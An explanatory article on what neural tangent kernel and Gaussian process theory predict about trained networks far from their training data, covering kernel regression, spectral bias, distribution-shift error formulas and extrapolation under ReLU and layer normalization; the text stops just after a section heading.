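# What kernel and Gaussian process theory predicts about trained neural networks far from their training data

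## How kernels and Gaussian processes describe a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels of the training examples. This procedure, called gradient descent, works directly on the outputs at the training inputs. The network's outputs for inputs unlike these are a by-product, and engineers usually find out what they are by testing the network.

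Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a very wide network (one with a great many units in each layer), trained in a certain way, behaves like kernel regression, an older statistical method. Kernel regression has an explicit formula for its predictions, so one can calculate in advance what such a network will predict. These predictions are the same as the mean of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The formula gives a value at every input, however far from the training data, so it also covers behavior off distribution, meaning on inputs that the training data made very unlikely or never contained. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks follow the formula that far out, and whether its predictions there are desirable.

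### Kernel regression and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are for the purpose of prediction. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 training program for alignment researchers, describes kernel prediction as a weighted average of the labels of nearby data points. This description is right if "average" is read loosely, since the weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

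Write X for the list of training inputs and y for the list of their labels. Let K be the table of kernel scores between every pair of training inputs, and k(x, X) the row of scores between a new input x and each training input. Kernel regression without noise predicts

f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

The product k(x, X)K⁻¹ is a list of weights, one for each training label. The inverse K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical training inputs do not count twice. It also makes the function pass exactly through the training labels. When x is a training input, k(x, X) is a row of K, so multiplying it by K⁻¹ gives that input's label a weight of 1 and every other label a weight of 0.

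Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, reach the same formula from probability. They define a Gaussian process as a set of random variables, possibly infinite, in which every finite selection follows a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of an unknown function at all possible inputs. A mean function (usually zero) and a kernel fix the whole process, and the kernel now gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Conditioning on the observed labels leaves a Gaussian distribution at every input x, with

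mean k(x, X) K⁻¹ y and variance k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

The mean is the kernel regression prediction, an equivalence that *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernels* (2025) treats as well known. The variance measures the remaining uncertainty. For a given kernel, it depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on their labels.

In this interpretation, the kernel is a prior, an assumption about which functions are plausible before seeing any data. Most common kernels encode a smoothness prior, which favors functions that change little between inputs that are similar under the kernel.

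### Two points and two kernels

A two-point data set shows how much the predictions depend on the choice of kernel. Suppose the label is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1.

Take first the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Its length scale is 1, which, as Rasmussen and Williams explain in their chapter *Regression*, is roughly how far one has to move before the function can change significantly. The two training inputs have a similarity of e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 to each other and 1 to themselves. Inverting that two-by-two table and multiplying by the labels gives the coefficients −0.337 and 2.204, so

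f(x) = −0.337 k(x, 0) + 2.204 k(x, 1).

This equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, matching the training data. At x = 2, the similarities to the two training inputs are 0.135 and 0.607, and the prediction is about 1.29. At x = 4, they are 0.0003 and 0.011, and the prediction is about 0.02. The function rises through the data and then falls back toward zero, the prior mean.

The kernel k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ describes a straight line w₁ + w₂x whose intercept and slope have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1. The table of scores has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the coefficients are 0 and 1, and the prediction is k(x, 1) = 1 + x. This line also fits both points exactly, and predicts 3 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 4.

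| Kernel | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exp(−(x − x′)²/2) | 1 | 2 | 1.29 ± 0.74 | 0.02 ± 1.00 |
| 1 + xx′ | 1 | 2 | 3 ± 0 | 5 ± 0 |

(The ± figures are one standard deviation, from the variance formula.)

Both rows fit the data, so the kernel alone determines what happens far away. Collecting more labels for inputs between 0 and 1 would not force the two to agree far from that interval. Whatever the labels, a finite sum of squared-exponential bumps centered in the interval eventually falls to zero, while the kernel 1 + xx′ can only produce a straight line.

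The error bars depend on the kernel just as much. With the squared-exponential kernel, the error bar at x = 4 is almost as wide as it was before any data were included. With the linear kernel, it is zero, but only because the kernel assumes the function is a line and two exact points determine a line. If the labels were noisy, the linear kernel's error bars would grow with the size of the input.

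### From gradient descent to the neural tangent kernel

Training a neural network doesn't involve choosing a kernel, so it is not obvious why one should appear. Sutherland's lecture notes, *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024), give the full derivation, which is short.

Let θ stand for all the weights, θ₀ for their random starting values, and f₀ for the untrained network. If the weights stay close to where they started, a first-order expansion approximates the network:

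f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. Each entry is the rate at which the output at x changes as one weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x, because ∇f(x) can be a complicated function of x. It is a linear regression model with fixed features, one per weight, plus a fixed offset f₀(x).

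Now train with the squared loss, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², in very small steps. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). Taking the dot product with ∇f(x) gives the effect on the output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set:

rate of change of f(x) = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs are similar under the NTK if the same changes to the weights move both outputs. When gradient descent corrects an error at a training input xᵢ, the output at another input x also changes, in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ). Training affects outputs outside the training set only in this way.

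If Θ stays fixed, the equation has an exact solution. After training time t,

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tΘ(X, X))) (y − f₀(X)).

The exponential factor makes some patterns in the labels fit sooner than others, which is where the theory locates spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. With enough time the factor vanishes and leaves the result that everything else builds on:

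f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

This is kernel regression again. Training starts from the network's random initial function, corrects its errors at the training inputs, and extends those corrections to other inputs according to the NTK.

The last term contains f₀(X), the untrained outputs at the training inputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) misprints it as f₀(x), the untrained output at the new input. The two versions agree at the training points but differ everywhere else. The misprint does not affect the paper's results, which concern the average over random initializations, where both f₀(X) and f₀(x) are zero.

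For a single network, f₀ does matter. Wherever Θ(x, X) is close to zero, the correction disappears and the trained network outputs f₀(x), the arbitrary value it gave before training. Averaging many networks trained from different random starts removes f₀ and leaves exactly the mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ.

So far the solution holds only for the linear approximation, but it carries over to actual networks when they are very wide. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers widen, the NTK of a randomly initialized network converges to a fixed kernel, which depends only on the depth, the activation function (the nonlinear function applied at each unit) and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that this kernel stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, then showed that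 the gap between a network of width n and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n throughout training. The gap shrinks because each weight in a wide network barely needs to move. Many tiny changes add up to a substantial change in the output, while the expansion around θ₀ stays accurate.

In simple cases one can write the limiting kernel down. For a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), where only the hidden weights train, Sutherland derives

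Θ(x, x′) = (x · x′) (π − angle between x and x′) / 2π.

The factor x · x′ grows with the size of the input. In this respect the network's kernel is much more like 1 + xx′ than like the squared exponential.

### The kernel of an untrained network

The same network also has a second kernel, which is easy to confuse with the NTK. The input to each unit of a wide random network is a sum of many independent random terms, so it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The outputs of the untrained network therefore form a Gaussian process, whose kernel is the average of f₀(x)f₀(x′) over random initializations. This kernel, often called the NNGP kernel, measures how similar a random network's outputs are at two inputs, while the NTK measures how similar its gradients are.

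Jacot and colleagues give an exact formula for how the NTK changes when a layer is added to a network. The new NTK has two parts. The first is the untrained-network kernel of the deeper network, which accounts for learning in the last layer. The second is the old NTK multiplied by a factor from the slopes of the activation function, which accounts for learning in the layers below. If only the last layer is trained, only the untrained-network kernel remains. Gradient descent then produces networks whose outputs, across random starts, follow the exact Bayesian posterior of the Gaussian process with that kernel.

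When all layers are trained, the network corresponds only partly to Bayesian inference. The average prediction uses the NTK, but the initial randomness comes from the untrained-network kernel, and Lee and colleagues show that the resulting spread of predictions is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. They tested the formulas by training 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training, while the posterior from the untrained-network kernel was similar but noticeably different.

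Off distribution, a single trained network therefore gives a prediction but no variance, and the disagreement among several networks is not the Gaussian process variance given earlier. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, approximate that variance by training extra networks on specially chosen targets. In their one-dimensional toy problem, five extra networks gave error bars that looked much like the exact ones.

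### What the theorem assumes

The limit theorem assumes that the hidden layers are very wide compared with the amount of data and that the learning rate is below a threshold set by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Θ(X, X). It also assumes that Θ(X, X) is invertible and that the initial weights have the conventional scale, which shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The closed formula also requires the squared loss.

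Most of these conditions don't hold in ordinary practice. Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as outputs grow on examples the network already gets right, so some outputs grow indefinitely. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation could become much worse late in such training. They also found that its error grows with the size of the data set, though making the network wider can offset this.

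The assumption that bears most directly on distant inputs is that x has length at most 1. Ziomek and colleagues argue that one can drop it without affecting the limit. This is correct at infinite width, where one fixes the input and lets the network grow, but in practice the network is fixed and the input varies. Sutherland gives a bound for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, in which the error of the linear approximation is at most proportional to the squared length of the input divided by the square root of the width. For the same movement of the weights, an input twice as large would need sixteen times the width to keep the same guarantee. The guarantee therefore weakens as inputs get larger, although the real error may be far smaller than the bound.

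The early experiments do not fill this gap, because their agreement with theory, though impressive, was all near the training data. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on four points of a circle and found that the outputs around the circle were distributed nearly as predicted, even at width 50. Lee and colleagues compared 100 networks with theory on blends of two training images, and their other tests used ordinary test images.

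For a finite network, one can also compute the empirical NTK, the kernel of the network at its current weights, instead of the infinite-width kernel. In the same experiments, the empirical NTK at initialization predicted training more accurately than the infinite-width kernel did. The empirical NTK of a network of width n starts at a distance of order 1/√n from the infinite-width kernel and moves only about 1/n during training.

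### The kernel regime and feature learning

Training is in the kernel regime when the NTK hardly changes, so that the network behaves like kernel regression. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this "lazy training" and showed that it is caused by the model's scale rather than by width itself. If a model's initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the weights stay in the region where the linear approximation holds. Almost any model with adjustable parameters can be made lazy this way, and a very wide network with conventional initialization becomes lazy because its scaling has the same effect.

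The alternative is feature learning, in which the network's internal representation, and so its NTK, changes during training to suit the task. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say everyone agrees that, at minimum, the activations of hidden units on a given input must move away from their initial values. Shrinking the last layer's weights in proportion to the width, instead of its square root, gives a different infinite-width limit in which features do change. The same contrast appears in small networks. With 200 hidden units and a small output multiplier, the hidden weights grew and lined up with the directions that mattered for the task. With a large multiplier, they hardly moved, though the loss still fell.

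Chizat and colleagues measured how much ordinary training depends on feature learning, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened residual network reached 91.0% test accuracy with standard training and 56.7% when they forced it into the kernel regime. For a second architecture, VGG-11, the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. Part of the gap arose because the linearized problem was numerically badly conditioned, which kept the residual network in the kernel regime to 55.0% even on its own training images. A linearized network that another group designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4%, still well below the results of standard training.

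Lee and colleagues were more optimistic, suggesting that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the kernel regime. They had trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10 and found that it closely tracked its linear approximation. This is compatible with the findings of Chizat's group, who did not deny that very wide networks are lazy but claimed that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. Later work mostly supports the claim by Chizat's group. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes practical networks as often operating far from the lazy limit, with a kernel that moves toward the target function during training. On some tasks, kernel methods provably need far more examples than networks do. Fine-tuning may be an exception. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that language models stay close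 to their linear approximation when developers train them further on a new task.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that the kernel regime lacks features. It argues that one can define features there that carry statistical correlations between data points and evolve during training, even as each individual weight converges to its initial value. This is largely a disagreement about the word "feature". In the infinite-width NTK limit the kernel does not change during training, which is what matters for predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

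Commenters on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* had a related disagreement. One side argued that a fixed prior would be a good theory if it reproduced how networks generalize, even if it didn't explain feature learning. The other replied that training on one task helps with a related one only because it changes the hidden units in useful ways, so a prior that ignored those changes would be unlikely to match real networks.

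*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a 2020 result by Pedro Domingos. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the change in the output at x is always a sum over training examples, even if the kernel changes during training. Each example contributes its error multiplied by the current NTK, added up over the course of training. In the kernel regime, one can calculate the final output everywhere at the start of training. Outside it, the sum depends on how the kernel changed. It can explain a prediction after training, but forecasting one requires first working out what features the network will learn.

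### Three kinds of distance from the data

"Far from the training data" can mean several things, such as being far away in ordinary distance or having low similarity under the kernel. Guo and colleagues note that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in terms of the network's gradients. It helps to sort unfamiliar inputs by how they differ from the training inputs.

Some inputs are larger than any in the training data. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose camera picks up pixels brighter than any in the training images, and they test networks on proteins bigger than those in the training set. The two-point example also uses a larger input. The important property of the kernel here is whether it falls toward zero, levels off or keeps increasing as one input grows.

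Other inputs combine familiar features in a new way. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives the example of a classifier that trained on lions in grass and huskies in snow and then receives a photograph of a lion in snow. Every pixel value is within the usual range, so no measure of the input's size would flag the photograph as unusual. The kernel gives it some similarity to each group of training images, and the prediction depends on whether the shared animal or the shared background produces the higher score.

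New content is a different case because the input contains something the training data never had. For example, Ziomek and colleagues predict age from photographs of people whose ethnic groups were absent from the training set. In an extreme case, one input coordinate is zero in every training example. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights that multiply this one. If the coordinate is nonzero in a new input, it enters the trained network through weights still at their random initial values.

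## Networks fitted to sums of sine waves

The exponential factor in the equation for kernel training implies that a network fits some patterns in its labels long before others. Sums of sine waves are a convenient test of this because the experimenter chooses the frequencies in the target. The experimenter can then measure how much of each wave the network has fitted at any stage of training by using a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies.

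### The order of fitting

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), with six layers of 256 units, on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves. The waves had frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1. The network fitted them in order of frequency, starting with the slowest. It did so even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest, which made the fastest wave contribute about a hundred times as much to the initial squared loss as the slowest.

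They also shifted a trained network's weights slightly in random directions. The high frequencies in its output deteriorated much sooner than the low ones, which suggests that high frequencies depend on a precise combination of many weights.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found the same order with a different activation function (tanh), a single hidden layer of 8,000 units and the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. They then looked for it in image classifiers, where "frequency" refers to how quickly the correct label changes as the pixel values change, not to how much fine detail a picture contains. A full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel dimensions is infeasible, so they averaged each image's label with those of similar images to get a smooth part and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The smooth part converged much faster on both MNIST, a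 set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. This also held for VGG16, a much larger convolutional network, and for the cross-entropy loss.

Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the MNIST labels as noise. Low-frequency noise harmed performance on clean validation data, but high-frequency noise hardly affected the best score during training, because the network had fitted the digits before it began to fit the noise. Stopping at that point gives nearly the right function, before further training adds the noise to it.

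### Why low frequencies come first

A kernel and a training distribution together define a set of basic patterns, the eigenfunctions. If p(x′) is the density of the training distribution, each eigenfunction φᵢ and its eigenvalue λᵢ satisfy

∫ Θ(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λᵢ φᵢ(x).

The left side is a weighted sum of φᵢ over the training distribution, with more weight on inputs similar to x. Because φᵢ is an eigenfunction, this sum equals φᵢ(x) multiplied by λᵢ. Slowly varying eigenfunctions have larger eigenvalues because their values at nearby inputs are similar and add up. When an eigenfunction varies rapidly, its positive and negative values mostly cancel, so its eigenvalue is small.

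Now write the network's remaining error as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients cᵢ. When the kernel is fixed, the training equation splits into a separate equation for each coefficient, dcᵢ/dt = −ηλᵢcᵢ, where η is the learning rate (and absorbs the number of examples). The solution is

cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) e^(−ηλᵢt).

The time needed to reduce a coefficient to 5% of its starting value is therefore about 3/(ηλᵢ), so a pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long.

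*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and training points spread evenly around a circle. By symmetry, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. With bias terms (a trainable constant added to each unit's input), the eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to 1/k² for odd k from 3 upward. For even k it is proportional to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)², which approaches 1/k² as k grows. Frequency 1 has an extra contribution that makes its eigenvalue larger than the formula for odd k predicts. These expressions give the following training times.

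| Frequency | Eigenvalue (up to a common factor) | Training time relative to frequency 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 |
| 50 | 0.0000406 | about 5,600 |

Frequency 10 takes 217 times as long to learn as frequency 1. The usual approximation, that training time grows as k², gives a factor of 100, which is too low because the first eigenvalue is unusually large. The approximation works well between higher frequencies, where frequency 50, for example, takes 100 times as long as frequency 5.

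*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) derives a matching rate for networks without bias terms. For inputs on a sphere in p dimensions, the nonzero eigenvalues fall as 1/kᵖ, which is 1/k² on a circle. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds with the same rate for two-layer networks with bias terms. If only the last layer trains, the bias toward low frequencies is much stronger, because the relevant kernel is then the untrained-network kernel. Its eigenvalues on a circle fall as 1/k⁴, so frequency 50 would take about 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 5.

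Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The time grew roughly as k^1.94 for both a shallow network with bias terms and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a residual network with ten. The deep networks had only 256 units per layer, so the law held for networks well short of the infinite-width limit. For points on an ordinary sphere, where the theory predicts k³, the measured exponents were between 2.74 and 3.13.

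The law predicts less accurately when a network will fit a whole function. In one demonstration, a network trained on a sum of two sine waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 to fit the sum. That is about 440 times as many passes, and the eigenvalues on the circle would account for a factor of only about 15.

The same eigenvalues also shape the finished function. Of the many functions that pass through a given set of labels, kernel regression gives the one with the smallest norm. Bietti and Mairal write this norm as the sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ, where aᵢ is the amount of each eigenfunction in the function and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. Patterns that are slow to learn have small eigenvalues and add a lot to this sum, so the finished function includes them only as far as needed to fit the labels. Spectral bias therefore affects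 predictions between the training points even when training runs to completion.

### What the favored patterns depend on

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for a source of the bias other than gradient descent. They evaluated untrained networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and measured the frequencies in the output. ReLU networks almost always computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became far more complex as the depth or the weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together made them more complex. An untrained GPT-2 language model also generated relatively simple, compressible sequences.

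This is compatible with the kernel account, in which the architecture and the scale of the initial weights fix the kernel before training starts. But it means that a low-frequency bias comes from particular design choices and isn't a property of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. Its untrained outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless.

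They then tested whether an architecture's bias before training carries over to trained networks. In one task, networks had to add several integers and classify the sum by its remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster. A ReLU network learned the rule for 10, but for 7 and 4 it could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations learned all three rules once the experimenters tuned a multiplier that controls the complexity they are biased toward. Others failed at every setting, so matching that complexity to the target's is not enough to learn the rule.

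In another experiment, the training labels matched both a handwritten digit and the color of a band beside it. Architectures with a strong bias toward simplicity relied on the color. The digit had the most influence in architectures biased toward an intermediate level of complexity, and less in those biased toward higher complexity. Both rules fit the training data, so the architecture's bias determined which one the network would follow when color and digit disagreed.

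Because the preferred patterns vary in this way, *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias through eigenfunctions. "Low frequency" then means a pattern with a large eigenvalue, which may not look like a slow wave. In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) changed the eigenvalues by multiplying each ReLU feature by a window that is nonzero only on a small part of the input range. In one-dimensional regression, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5 at the same model size. With a loss that measures errors in the function's slope, which is common when networks solve physics equations, networks with the same design learned high frequencies before low ones.

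Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn fast waves more easily when the inputs lie along a more convoluted curve in the input space. A wave can then be fast along the curve while the function that produces it varies slowly across the surrounding space. Engineers get a similar effect by giving the network sines and cosines of the input instead of the input itself, which concentrates the kernel on a chosen band of frequencies.

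*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) makes this dependence explicit for networks whose width, and then depth, is taken to infinity. The result covers activations such as tanh and sine, with initial weights at the one critical setting where information about the input survives through all the layers. The NTK is then exactly proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs. That correlation depends on the activation function and on how correlated the inputs are, so encoding the same data differently can change which patterns the network learns first.

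### Extending a pattern beyond the data

A function built mainly from patterns with large eigenvalues is usually smooth over the training distribution. Its values elsewhere depend on how those patterns continue, and the kernel determines this. Dividing the eigenfunction equation by λᵢ gives

φᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) ∫ Θ(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) p(x′) dx′.

The integral uses φᵢ only where there are training data, but x can be any input. With a finite training set, the integral becomes a sum over the training inputs. Combining the extended patterns then gives exactly the kernel regression formula, so the extension is fully predictable in this sense.

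It is also fragile when λᵢ is small. On the training distribution, the integral is small because of cancellation, and dividing by λᵢ brings the eigenfunction back to ordinary size. At other inputs the cancellation may fail, and dividing by λᵢ then magnifies what remains. Suppose each eigenfunction has an average square of 1 on the training data. The sum of λᵢφᵢ(x)² over all eigenfunctions can't exceed Θ(x, x), so |φᵢ(x)| can't exceed √(Θ(x, x)/λᵢ). If Θ(x, x) = 1, this bound is 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.25 and 100 for an eigenvalue of 0.0001.

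This is only an upper limit. With the squared-exponential kernel, for example, every eigenfunction falls to zero far from the data, although those with small eigenvalues can grow a great deal first. But dividing by a small eigenvalue also magnifies errors. If the kernel of a real network differs from the theoretical kernel by 0.001, the extension of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.0001 can be wrong by as much as 10. Label noise that resembles such a pattern has a similar effect.

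On the circle, a network without bias terms has eigenvalues of exactly zero for frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on, so it can't represent these waves. Basri and colleagues trained the last layer of such a network on 51 points from cos 3θ. It passed through every point but swung wildly between them, because it had combined even frequencies that happened to agree with cos 3θ at those 51 angles. On a finite set of points, the kernel table still has small positive eigenvalues for these patterns, so the training error doesn't show the problem. Adding bias terms fixes this, because they give the odd frequencies eigenvalues of ordinary size.

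Too little data can also make a rapidly varying target look like a slowly varying one, an effect known in signal processing as aliasing. Xu and colleagues used it to explain why networks generalize badly on parity, the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. They trained on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs of length ten. The labels in that sample contained low-frequency patterns that the full function lacks. According to their explanation, the network's usual preference for low frequencies, which doesn't suit parity, makes it fit these accidental patterns first, so its output on the remaining inputs is wrong.

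Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions, suits some targets very well. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used small networks to reconstruct correlation functions from conformal field theory, which describes systems including materials at a phase transition. They trained each network on a symmetry relating the function's values at z and 1 − z, fixed its behavior near z = 0, and supplied its value at one point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the trained networks came within a few percent of the physically correct one in every example where the answer was known. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to spectral bias, since the correct functions were among the smoothest candidates. ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks, did worse than networks with smooth activations.

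Here the networks lacked labels, but the symmetry condition applied across the whole interval, so the result is little evidence about inputs outside the training range. Smoothness alone gives only a weak guarantee there. For a two-layer ReLU kernel, Bietti and Mairal bound how much a function can change between two inputs. If both inputs have length 1 and are 0.01 apart, the change is at most 0.12 times the function's norm. At a distance of 1, the bound is 3 times the norm, which is too loose to be very useful.

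### Errors under a changed test distribution

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Suppose the true function contains an amount aᵢ of each eigenfunction, and there are P training examples. Averaged over possible training sets, the prediction is

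f(x) = Σᵢ [Pλᵢ/(Pλᵢ + κ)] aᵢ φᵢ(x).

The number κ comes from solving an equation that involves P, all the eigenvalues and the strength of any regularization (a penalty on complicated functions). The fraction in brackets is the share of each pattern that the model has learned, and it approaches 1 once P is much larger than κ/λᵢ. The missing share, κ/(Pλᵢ + κ), depends only on training. How much it costs depends on the test distribution, through what Canatar and colleagues call the overlap matrix:

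Oᵢⱼ = average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test distribution.

When the test and training distributions are the same, each pattern has an average square of 1 and errors in different patterns don't interact, so the overlap matrix is the identity. Under a different test distribution, Oᵢᵢ measures how large pattern i becomes on the test inputs, and the off-diagonal entries determine whether errors in different patterns add up or cancel. Patterns with small eigenvalues can therefore add a lot of error, because the model learns the smallest share of them and they can grow the most outside the training distribution.

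For example, with a linear kernel, if the training inputs have standard deviation σ in some direction, the corresponding eigenfunction is the input's coordinate in that direction divided by σ, and its eigenvalue is proportional to σ². If the standard deviation is 0.01 in training and 1 at test time, the overlap entry for that direction is 10,000. An error too small to notice in training then contributes 10,000 times as much to the average squared loss at test time.

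If the training inputs don't vary in some direction, kernel regression assigns that direction no effect, however much data it is trained on. In one of their simulations, the inputs had 120 dimensions and the target depended on 60 of them. Training data that covered only 30 or 40 dimensions left an error that more data didn't remove. With few examples, though, covering 40 dimensions worked better than covering 60, because the target depended mostly on those 40 and the model learned them faster.

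A change of distribution can also reduce the error. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines and used gradient descent to find test distributions on which the predicted error was especially low or especially high. The learning curves of networks with 2,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions in both cases. This is good evidence for the formula, but the experiment only changed how often each image appeared. The test images came from the same pool as the training images, so the experiment didn't test the formula on new kinds of images.

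The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and it describes neural networks only in the kernel regime. Calculating the error also requires knowing the test distribution and the true function. Kernel regression needs neither to make predictions, so one can calculate the model's output for an unfamiliar input without knowing how wrong it is.

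## Predicting beyond the range of the training data

An input x = tv, where v is a fixed direction, moves away from the origin in a straight line as t grows and eventually becomes much larger than any training input. The kernel regression coefficients Θ(X, X)⁻¹y depend only on the training set, so the prediction at x changes only because the similarity between x and each training input changes.

### Three laws for distant inputs

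With some kernels, such as the squared exponential, the similarity of two inputs depends only on the distance between them and fades to zero as that distance grows. So far from the data, the prediction and its error bar return to what they were before training, as in the two-point example. People who use Gaussian processes directly often choose such kernels, but common network architectures don't produce them.

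ReLU networks follow a different law. The one-hidden-layer kernel given earlier, which has no bias terms, is Θ(x, x′) = (x · x′)(π − angle between x and x′)/2π. Multiplying x by a positive number t multiplies the dot product by t and leaves the angle unchanged, so

Θ(tx, x′) = tΘ(x, x′), and therefore f(tx) = Θ(tx, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y = t f(x).

The prediction scales in proportion to the input, so along any direction from the origin it follows a straight line and grows without limit unless the slope is zero. Training the output weights as well adds a second term to the kernel, which scales in the same way.

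Layer normalization, which many modern architectures use, stops this growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. In a wide first layer, that standard deviation is proportional to the length of the input (counting the bias as an extra coordinate fixed at 1). Normalization therefore divides the ReLU kernel by the lengths of both inputs, which leaves cos(angle) × (π − angle)/2π. As t grows, the angles approach fixed values and the prediction levels off at a value that can differ between directions and need not be the prior mean. Ziomek and colleagues prove more generally that if a network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalization, its kernel depends only on an angle of this kind.

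Applied to the two labels used earlier (1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1), the three laws give these predictions:

| Kernel | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 16 | Very large x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential | 1.29 ± 0.74 | 0.02 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 1.00 |
| ReLU | 2.57 ± 0.77 | 3.80 ± 1.89 | 6.37 ± 4.09 | 11.56 ± 8.50 | close to 0.65x + 1.10 |
| ReLU with layer normalization | 1.72 ± 0.35 | 1.44 ± 0.46 | 1.27 ± 0.51 | 1.18 ± 0.53 | 1.08 ± 0.55 |

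(The two ReLU kernels include a bias, and only the hidden weights train. The ± figures are one standard deviation.)

Far from the data, the ReLU prediction has a slope of 0.65 ± 0.55, so its error bar grows almost as fast as the prediction itself. With layer normalization, the error bar levels off at 0.55, below its value of 0.71 before training, so training reduces the uncertainty even for an infinitely distant input. In a single ReLU network, the random contribution from the function it had before training also grows with the input.

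### How soon a ReLU network becomes linear

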